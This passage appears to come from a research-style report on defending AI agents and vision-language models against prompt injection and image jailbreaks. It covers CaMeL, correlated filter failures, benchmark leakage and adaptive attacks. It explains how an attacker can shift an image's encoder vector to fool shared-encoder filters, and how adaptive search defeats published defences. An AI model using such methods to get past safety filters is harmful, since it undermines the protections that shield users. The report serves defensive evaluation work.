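Confirmations take time, and people get used to clicking "yes". If a clerk spends 30 seconds checking each of 400 payments a month, the checks take over three hours. The company could reduce that time by asking for confirmation only when the account number differs from the one on file. The clerk would then see few confirmations, each with a clear reason to look closely. However, a fraudster who had already changed the account on file would trigger no warning.

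A more elaborate design separates planning from reading. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, uses one model to write a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from untrusted material. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, so a hidden instruction can change a value but cannot add a step. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from, so a rule can forbid payments to an account number from an untrusted source.

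CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. This seven-point loss is modest for a security guarantee that does not depend on recognising attacks. However, the tasks were mainly text-based, and the approach suits work that the system can plan in advance. An agent that operates a screen often has to look at each page before deciding what to do next, which makes it much harder to separate the plan from the untrusted material.

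The simplest restriction is to disable an input type that a task does not need. If suppliers can send structured electronic invoices, a company can turn off image uploads, which removes attacks through pixels, resizing and faint print. This also avoids flaws in the software that decodes images and video, such as the one in vLLM. However, the clerk has to type in the occasional paper invoice. Text inputs can also still contain planted instructions.

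### Two filters that miss the same attacks

Developers often stack filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose filters $A$ and $B$ each miss 10 per cent of attacks. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

If filters $A$ and $B$ each miss 10 per cent of attacks, those rates alone don't determine how many attacks get past both. If the filters fail independently, $0.10 \times 0.10 = 1$ per cent get through. If $B$ misses half of the attacks that $A$ misses, 5 per cent get through. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, 10 per cent get through, and the second filter adds nothing.

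Two image filters may fail together because they use the same encoder. Each filter consists of the encoder $g$ followed by its own classifier, so the filters compute $f_A(g(v))$ and $f_B(g(v))$. If an attacker alters a harmful image $v$ until its vector equals that of a harmless image $v'$, then

$$g(v+\delta) = g(v') \quad \Rightarrow \quad f_A(g(v+\delta)) = f_A(g(v')) \ \text{ and } \ f_B(g(v+\delta)) = f_B(g(v'))$$

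Both filters now treat the harmful image exactly like the harmless one, even if their classifiers are very different. In practice, the two images' vectors will be close but not identical, so the classifiers may still disagree. But few good public encoders exist and many companies use them, so filters from different suppliers may share an encoder without the customer knowing.

If a filter shares an encoder with the main model, neither can distinguish an altered image from a harmless one with the same vector, so the main model would not receive the harmful content. The danger is greater when the filter and the model interpret an image differently, for example when the filter checks the full-size image and the model receives a reduced version.

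A developer can make failures more independent by combining checks that use different information, such as a text filter on the input, a classifier on the reply and a comparison with the supplier's records. The developer should then measure how many attacks get past all of them. Independent filters also produce more false alarms in total. If two filters each wrongly flag 2 per cent of honest inputs, together they flag 3.96 per cent when their errors are independent, but only 2 per cent when they flag the same inputs.

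Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get past even a good combination of defences. If 1 per cent of attacks succeed, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Benchmarks that reveal the danger in the text

Hu and colleagues argue that many multimodal safety benchmarks don't test whether a model understands the image, because the typed question already reveals the danger. They call this visual safety information leakage. Let $J(T, I)$ be a safety judge's verdict on a question $T$ with an image $I$, and $J(T)$ its verdict on the question alone. An unsafe pair has leakage if

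$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

A model can refuse correctly without using the image if the question alone is unsafe. In VLSafe, the judge rated 91.35 per cent of the image-question pairs as unsafe. For 91.08 per cent of all pairs, it also rated the question alone as unsafe, so the image was needed for only 0.27 per cent. This figure was also below 1 per cent in the three other benchmarks checked.

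This leakage explains why training on text alone looked so effective. In the earlier table, LLaVA-1.5-7B with this training responded safely to 99.64 per cent of VLSafe requests but only 13.99 per cent of VLSBench requests. To build VLSBench, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful questions as harmless ones, paired them with collected or generated images, and removed pairs that did not match or were not dangerous. They reviewed the final set by hand.

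Leaky benchmarks are arguably still realistic tests, because users do type harmful requests and attach pictures. LLaVA's failure on VLSafe was serious even though the harmful requests were stated in the text. A defence that fixes this failure is useful, provided its developers don't claim it also recognises danger in images.

The results also suggest that text-only training is useful. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it raised the share of safe replies on VLSBench from 13.77 to 67.42 per cent, and training with images raised it by only another 11 points. Most of the improvement in that model therefore came from text, even with the leakage removed. A better vision-language model may be able to apply what it learns from text when it processes images.

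VLSBench also has problems. When Hu and colleagues removed the image from 200 requests, the share of Qwen2-VL-7B's replies judged safe rose from 16.0 to 29.5 per cent, although the remaining questions were supposed to be harmless. The model may have declined because the image was missing, and the judge could have counted that as a safe refusal. GPT-4o helped to write the questions, filtered them and judged the replies, so any error in how it classifies dangerous content could affect every stage.

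A prompt telling LLaVA to consider safety improved its results more than any of the training methods did. The prompt raised safe replies from 6.6 to 44.5 per cent on 500 of the requests, while the best training method reached 35.47 per cent on the full set. However, the test did not include attempts to get round the prompt.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues argue that most published defences look stronger than they are because their developers test them on old attacks. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. An automated attacker proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Over 500 people also tried to break defences by hand in a competition.

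Attack success rates near zero were originally reported for most of the 12 defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Spotlighting, one of the defences, marks off trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 per cent of the time, compared with over 95 per cent for adapted ones. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every task.

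A developer could object that few real attackers have such resources. The researchers did not tightly limit computing power, and in the filter tests their search received confidence scores that a commercial service would normally hide. A provider can also suspend an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests. Nasr and colleagues answer that a defence is not secure if it fails after a day of computing on ordinary hardware, and that one successful attack can be reused against many victims. They accept that filters help against careless or unskilled attackers, as long as nobody relies on filters alone.

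Their tests used text, so they don't give a success rate for images, but there is little reason to expect images to be safer. The researchers describe their automated text attacks as less reliable than PGD is for images, so an attacker with white-box access to an image filter would have a better tool than the researchers had. The weak transfer of jailbreak images between models may give some protection against attackers without that access.

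People can adapt image attacks without computing anything. In *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, Croft describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 in which participants used images to attack six models. The organiser, the security company Gray Swan, confirmed 14,448 jailbreaks among 41,233 submissions, or about 35 per cent. Participants could learn from failures and submit variations of an attack that worked, so this figure does not measure how often a typical attempt succeeds. Determined participants still found thousands of attacks that worked, though these may be variations on a smaller number.

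Evaluations from 2026 tend to address either leakage or adaptive attacks, but not both. Azulay and colleagues mostly avoided leakage by pairing pictures with typed text that contains no harmful terms, but they did not adapt their attacks to the guard model. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker in its injection tests on Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the results more realistic, but did not test images separately.

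No public evaluation of a current flagship model appears to combine harmless typed questions where the danger is only in the image, attackers who know how the defence works and can keep trying, and a matched set of harmless requests with similar pictures. Without the matched set, a defence could score well simply by refusing more often.
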